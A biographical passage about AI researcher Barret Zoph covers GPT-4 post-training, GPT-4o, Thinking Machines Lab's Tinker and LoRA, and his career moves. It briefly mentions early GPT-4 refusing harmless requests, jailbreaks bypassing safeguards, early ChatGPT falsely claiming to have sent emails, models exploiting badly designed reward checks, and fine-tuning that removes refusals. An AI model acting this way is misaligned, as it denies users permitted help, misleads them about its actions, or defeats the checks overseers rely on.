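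The GPT-4 report describes the work of the whole team, on which Zoph led training. The team found that ordinary RLHF left the model unreliable on dangerous requests, sometimes because the instructions to the people comparing answers had been too vague. The model might give advice on committing a crime or refuse a harmless request.

To give more precise feedback, the team used GPT-4 itself to grade the chatbot's responses, in what it called rule-based reward models. GPT-4 received each response, usually with the user's request, and a rubric written by a person. It then sorted the response into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, forbidden content, or a safe answer. The team rewarded refusals of harmful requests. It also rewarded answers to a separate set of requests known to be harmless, so that the model could not score well by refusing everything.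 When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused and warned that smoking is harmful. The later version still warned against smoking but also suggested places to buy them.

GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content, and it followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, GPT-4 produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures compare two different base models, so they do not isolate the effect of post-training. Results on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs facts with attractive falsehoods, are better evidence of that effect. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much better after it, though the team had not checked whether the test questions had leaked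 into the RLHF data. Users could still get around the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose.

Post-training also made GPT-4's calibration significantly worse on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. The pre-trained GPT-4 had been highly calibrated on these questions. Schulman's account of the two stages suggests that calibration got worse because pre-training rewards a model for putting accurate probabilities on the next token, whereas post-training rewards it for answers that people like, which does nothing to keep the probabilities accurate.

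### The GPT-4o demonstration

On 13 May 2024 Zoph appeared in the live broadcast that introduced GPT-4o, a single model for text, images and sound. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, brought him and Mark Chen on stage as "two of our research leads", according to a transcript by the note-taking service Coconote.

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's voice mode used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into speech. This took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and the speaker's tone was lost because the second model received only text. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o responded in 0.32 seconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation.

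Chen and Zoph showed that a user could interrupt the assistant. Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024) describes how it also coached a staff member through deep breaths and told a story in a dramatic voice, then a robotic one, and finally in song. In another demonstration, the assistant read an algebra equation through a phone's camera and gave hints instead of the answer.

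Gizmodo wrote in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4 Omni's Voice Capabilities and They're Jaw Dropping* that the conversation mostly worked well. Fortune (2024) reported that the audio often cut out and that, after the algebra, the assistant said in a flirtatious-sounding voice, "Wow, that's quite the outfit you've got on."

OpenAI's safety tests would probably have missed a remark like this. The company converted its written tests to audio to check whether GPT-4o's safety training also worked in speech. The spoken answers did as well as the written ones. They avoided unsafe content almost every time, and 91% of harmless requests got a proper answer, compared with 89% in writing. But the automatic grader worked from a transcript of each answer, so the tests could not measure tone of voice.

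### Public statements on alignment and risk

Zoph has published little about alignment under his own name. On his homepage, he wrote that his team worked on "alignment, tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, Search, multi-modality and much more", but he did not explain there what he meant by alignment or how much of the team's time it took. Judging by their titles, the talks and interviews listed on the page are about sparse models, automated design and reinforcement learning, and none is about safety.

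Zoph described post-training most fully in the abstract of a seminar that he and Schulman gave at Stanford on 28 January 2025, Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025). Both had left OpenAI by then, although the page still gives Zoph's old title. They promised a history of ChatGPT from its first prototypes to a large-scale product, and an account of the difficulties of post-training. The abstract lists "addressing alignment issues" between fine-tuning for conversation and preparing a model for large-scale use. It gives ethical considerations, factual accuracy and a better understanding of context as open problems.

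The abstract presents alignment as a practical part of building an assistant that behaves well. It does not discuss whether people could control systems much more capable than themselves. But it is a short advertisement for a joint talk, and either speaker may have written it, so it does not show what Zoph thinks about that question.

Schulman had told Patel in their interview that if human-level AI came much sooner than expected, OpenAI might want to slow down training and deployment, and the leading developers would probably need to agree on limits. He also thought RLHF felt "very safe", because the model is trained only to write a message that a person will approve of, but he was more cautious about training models for long tasks with tools. Zoph worked closely with Schulman but may not share these views.

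Zoph's homepage, the seminar abstract and his resignation note contain no position on extinction risk, regulation or whether AI companies should slow down. The emergent-abilities paper, which he co-wrote, said that larger models might acquire harmful abilities. The GPT-4 report, which credits him for work on model safety, said that some of its expert testing had looked ahead to risks such as power-seeking by very advanced AI. The first had 16 authors and the second had hundreds of contributors, so neither is good evidence of his personal priorities.

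### Rewards that a program can check

Since Zoph left OpenAI, post-training has moved towards tasks whose answers a program can check. In 2022 OpenAI had described the lack of a source of truth as a problem for RL. Mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass a set of tests provide one, so developers can reward the model for being right instead of for pleasing a judge. Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025) treats this as a third kind of post-training, after instruction tuning and learning from preferences, and estimates that post-training can take 40% or more of the total computation for models like o1. OpenAI used ten times as much computation for RL on o1's successor, o3, and still saw clear gains. The older stages remain in use. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes supervised fine-tuning as a necessary foundation and RLHF as the stage that makes a model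 more flexible and engaging. The mathematics has changed less than the reward. Josh McGrath of OpenAI, interviewed for Latent Space's *State of Post-Training: From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* in December 2025, described RLHF and RL with checkable rewards as policy-gradient methods that differ in their data. With checkable rewards, the field has returned to something like Zoph's architecture search, where the reward was also a result that a program could measure. These rewards do not help with questions of taste or judgement, and a model can still exploit a badly designed check.

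### Resignation

Zoph announced his resignation on 25 September 2024, the same day as Murati and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer. In the note that Neowin published, he called it "a personal decision" about the next phase of his career and said it felt like a natural point to explore opportunities elsewhere. He thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, for their support, and McGrew for being an excellent manager. He wrote that he was very optimistic about the company's future, and the note contains no criticism of OpenAI, its approach to safety or its plans.

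Altman told employees that the three had made their decisions "independently of each other and amicably". He said Murati had told him of hers only that morning, and that its timing made it sensible to announce all three departures together and arrange a single handover. He admitted the change was abrupt, but said Murati thought a slower departure would have leaked. The three farewell notes are consistent with his account, though Zoph and Murati were soon working together again at Thinking Machines Lab.

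Chen, who had presented GPT-4o with Zoph, took charge of research as senior vice president, alongside the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fedus took over the post-training team.

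## Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI again and Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026

Zoph and Mira Murati announced their resignations from OpenAI on the same day in September 2024 and launched a company together within five months. Murati began raising money less than a month after she left, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. People close to her said she had no clear product in mind yet and was concentrating on recruiting researchers, especially from OpenAI.

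Thinking Machines Lab launched publicly in February 2025 with Murati as chief executive and Zoph as chief technology officer. Contrary Research lists four other founders: Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch, Luke Metz and John Schulman, who had built OpenAI's post-training team with Zoph. Weights & Biases' *Thinking Machines Lab* puts the whole founding team at 29 people. Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

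Thinking Machines Lab gave three reasons for its existence: scientists' understanding of the most advanced systems lagged behind their capabilities, a few laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train them, and users found them hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The company promised to publish papers and code often, and to build systems that work alongside people instead of concentrating only on fully autonomous ones. It also intended to build models at the frontier in science and programming.

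In July 2025, before releasing a product, Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, call this the largest seed round (first major investment round) in Silicon Valley's history. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD also invested.

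### The company's statement on safety

Thinking Machines Lab calls its approach to safety "empirical and iterative". It believes the most effective measures combine advance research with careful real-world testing. The company promised to prevent misuse of its released models while giving users as much freedom as possible, and to share its methods for building safe systems with the rest of the industry. It also promised to speed up other people's alignment research by publishing code, datasets and model specs (documents that set out how a model should behave). The July 2025 version of the page contains the same commitments, so they were company policy while Zoph was chief technology officer. The statement is unsigned, and it is unclear how far it reflects his own views.

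It rests on the belief that methods developed for current systems will also help with more capable ones. The company's two examples are red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and monitoring after release. This belief has some merit, because developers can observe and correct the faults of a model that exists, as OpenAI did when early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails. But tests on smaller models would miss a harmful emergent ability, a risk that Zoph and his co-authors had raised at Google, and monitoring would find it only after release. The statement sets no level of risk or capability at which the company would delay or withhold a model.

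### Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025, initially as a private trial with a waiting list. Tinker is an application programming interface (API) that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models by sending commands from their own programs to the company's computers. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, the first models offered were from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families.

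Fine-tuning a large model usually means splitting the work across many GPUs, synchronizing them and recovering when one crashes. With Tinker, the customer writes a script as though for a single machine, choosing the model, supplying the data, and picking a ready-made loss function or writing a new one. Thinking Machines schedules the job, assigns the GPUs and handles failures. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), it also manages checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. To switch from a small model to a very large mixture of experts, the customer changes one name in the code.

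In its launch announcement, Thinking Machines Lab said that a few basic commands can express most post-training methods. One of them, `sample`, generates text from the model. Another, `forward_backward`, runs text through the model, measures the loss and calculates how each trainable weight should change to reduce it. For supervised fine-tuning, a customer applies `forward_backward` to example answers. For RL, the customer uses `sample` to get several answers to a problem, such as an algebra question, scores them with a program, and then applies `forward_backward` to the scored answers. The company also published the Tinker Cookbook, a free library of post-training methods, because good results depend on getting many details right.

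Before the launch, a Princeton group used Tinker to train models that prove mathematical theorems, and a Stanford group trained one on chemistry problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used it for RL on difficult tasks in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its operators. This was an early example of the help the company had promised outside researchers.

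Tinker also exposes a tension in the safety statement. A customer who controls the data and the loss can make a model more useful, but could also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anyone with enough hardware can already do this to an open-weight model, so the service only makes such changes cheaper and easier. But the jobs run on the company's own machines, where it has a chance to notice misuse that it couldn't see on a customer's machines.

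### How low-rank fine-tuning works

Tinker does not change the original weights of a model. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method from 2021 that leaves those weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. LoRA replaces a matrix W with:

$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here A and B are thin matrices, r is their shared dimension, called the rank, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 in total, one for every 128 weights in W.

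When a list of 4,096 numbers reaches this layer, A condenses it into 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections to the layer's normal output. The corrections can therefore depend on only 16 features of the input, which are learned during training. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves as it did before.

Training only a small number of weights mainly saves memory. Ordinary training has to store several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts, often at high precision, so it usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model. LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running the model. Many customers can also share one copy of the frozen model, each with a separate small pair of matrices, so Tinker can run several customers' jobs on the same machines.

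In the example above, LoRA cuts the number of trained weights by more than 99% but cuts computation by only about a third. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications for each token: N² each to produce the output, pass the error back to earlier layers and work out the changes to W. LoRA skips the last of these steps but adds 6Nr multiplications for its own matrices. This reduces the total in the example from 50.3 million to 33.9 million.

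It was an open question whether models trained with LoRA perform as well as fully fine-tuned ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. Schulman and his colleagues searched separately in every condition for the best learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. This made the comparison fairer, because the best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning.

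LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of example answers. On larger sets, it learned at the same pace until it ran short of capacity and then fell behind, which happened sooner at lower ranks. In some cases it also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising the rank did not help.

Many researchers had applied LoRA only to a transformer's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Schulman's team got clearly better results by applying it to the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trained weights (0.24 billion, versus 0.25 billion for attention).

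For RL, a rank of 1 matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The team explained this by counting information. A policy-gradient method learns from one reward at the end of each answer, and if the reward only marks the answer right or wrong, it carries at most one bit. In one experiment the model gave 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, so training supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 matrices for that model had 3 million parameters, far more than needed to store that information. Training on example answers supplies much more information, roughly one bit per token. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the same matrices could memorise at most some 6 million tokens, which is not a large dataset.

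Thinking Machines Lab sells a service built on LoRA and so had a commercial interest in this result, but it published its settings in detail, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the experiments with free software. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious reservation. It found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weights, so two models with equal scores on the training task may differ in other ways. Schulman's team measured prediction error and success at mathematics, which would not reveal a difference in, for example, how a model responds to dangerous requests.

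Fine-tuning remained central to Thinking Machines Lab after Zoph left. The company later released Inkling, an open-weight model. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company presented Inkling as a good base for customers to adapt with Tinker, not as the strongest model available.

### Zoph's part in the company

Tinker is a tool for post-training, Zoph's speciality, and he was chief technology officer when it came out. His own contribution is hard to establish because the launch announcement names no staff and *LoRA Without Regret* names only Schulman as an author.

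He may not have been directing the technical work at the time. The Independent, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Zoph moved to an individual technical role with fewer responsibilities in July 2025. This came from unnamed sources, but Zoph largely confirmed the change of role, telling the Journal that managers commonly go back to individual work, that he had done so for two months and contributed to several projects, and that he had taken time off in the winter for personal reasons. He evidently kept his title, since Murati did not name a successor until January 2026.

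### The dismissal in January 2026

Murati dismissed Zoph on 14 January 2026. She wrote on X that the company had "parted ways" with him and that Soumith Chintala would be the new chief technology officer. The same day, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another early member of Thinking Machines Lab, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

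The two sides disagree about the reason. According to the Journal, Murati said in a statement to employees that there had been problems with Zoph's performance and conduct. Zoph told the Journal that the company had fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never told him the reason was poor performance or unethical conduct, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

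Simo defended Zoph in a memo to OpenAI's staff, which Kahn and Goldman quote from Bloomberg News. She wrote that he had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday. She mentioned the reports of "unethical reasons" and wrote, "We do not share these concerns." She also said publicly that the hire had been in preparation for several weeks.

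Other versions of the complaint against him are unverified. The technology publication Core Memory reported that Murati had spoken to staff about "unethical conduct". An unnamed person told The Information that she had cited poor performance and speaking with competitors. Zoph's denial covers the allegations of unethical conduct and poor performance. The claim that he spoke with competitors does not imply that he gave away secrets, because negotiating a job with OpenAI would itself count as speaking with one.

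The Journal also described a tense meeting two days before the dismissal, which fits Simo's dates. It reported that Zoph and two others argued that he should have more power to make decisions, and that Murati responded by asking why he had not been doing his job in recent months. If that is accurate, she criticised his work to him directly before the dismissal, though not necessarily as grounds for it.

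Parts of both accounts could be true. Simo's timeline supports Zoph's claim that he was already leaving, although she had just hired him and so was not a neutral witness. It does not show whether Murati was also unhappy with his work. Zoph's denial mainly concerns what the company told him, rather than what Murati told everyone else.

The company was losing other people too. Tulloch had gone to Meta late in 2025, and within a day of Zoph's dismissal there were reports that two more researchers were leaving. Kahn and Goldman point to the higher pay and greater computing power that large AI companies can offer. A former OpenAI researcher told them that money was the main reason for the departures. The researcher also said that the lack of a clear product direction had frustrated some staff, but that the company had since resolved this. According to The Next Web, about a third of the founding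 team had left by August 2026.

### Selling to businesses at OpenAI

Zoph reported to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to Zoph, according to Simo's post, which Dataconomy reproduced. Kahn and Goldman thought it telling that the three were not working under Mark Chen, the head of research. They suggested that the returning staff might want to do more applied work than they could do at Thinking Machines Lab.

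Shortly after Zoph returned, OpenAI said he would lead its push to sell AI to businesses. Field (2026), in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, gives his position as head of enterprise AI sales, and Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) adds that he sold Codex, OpenAI's set of coding tools. His earlier posts had all been in research or technical management. The new post was important because OpenAI had promised to drop its "side quests" and concentrate on its main sources of revenue, including business customers and coding, before selling shares to the public.

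In April Simo began a medical leave that she expected to last several weeks, and OpenAI divided responsibilities among its other executives, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported. Zoph left in June, five months after arriving. OpenAI confirmed his departure to Field, and he posted a farewell message on the company's internal chat system. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a public reason. The timing alone does not show that his departure was related to Simo's absence.

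### Google DeepMind

On 26 August 2026 Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research. Google had merged Google Brain, his old laboratory, with DeepMind in 2023. According to IT之家, Google spokesperson Thomas Schoenfelder said the company looked forward to Zoph bringing his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini, its main family of AI models. The job moves him from sales back to the kind of work he led at OpenAI until 2024.

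He arrived during a reorganisation. Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive earlier that month, and staff had learned at a meeting on 6 August that some teams were moving from DeepMind into the parent company, two people told Reuters. The Next Web interpreted Zoph's appointment as an attempt to hold the research side together while the rest of the organisation turned towards products. It described his work as mostly architecture search and large-scale training, and wrote that neither he nor Google had named a team or an area of work for him. Schoenfelder's statement gave both, and it counts against The Next Web's interpretation. Zoph's experience in post-training suits the shift towards products at least as well as an effort to protect research from it.
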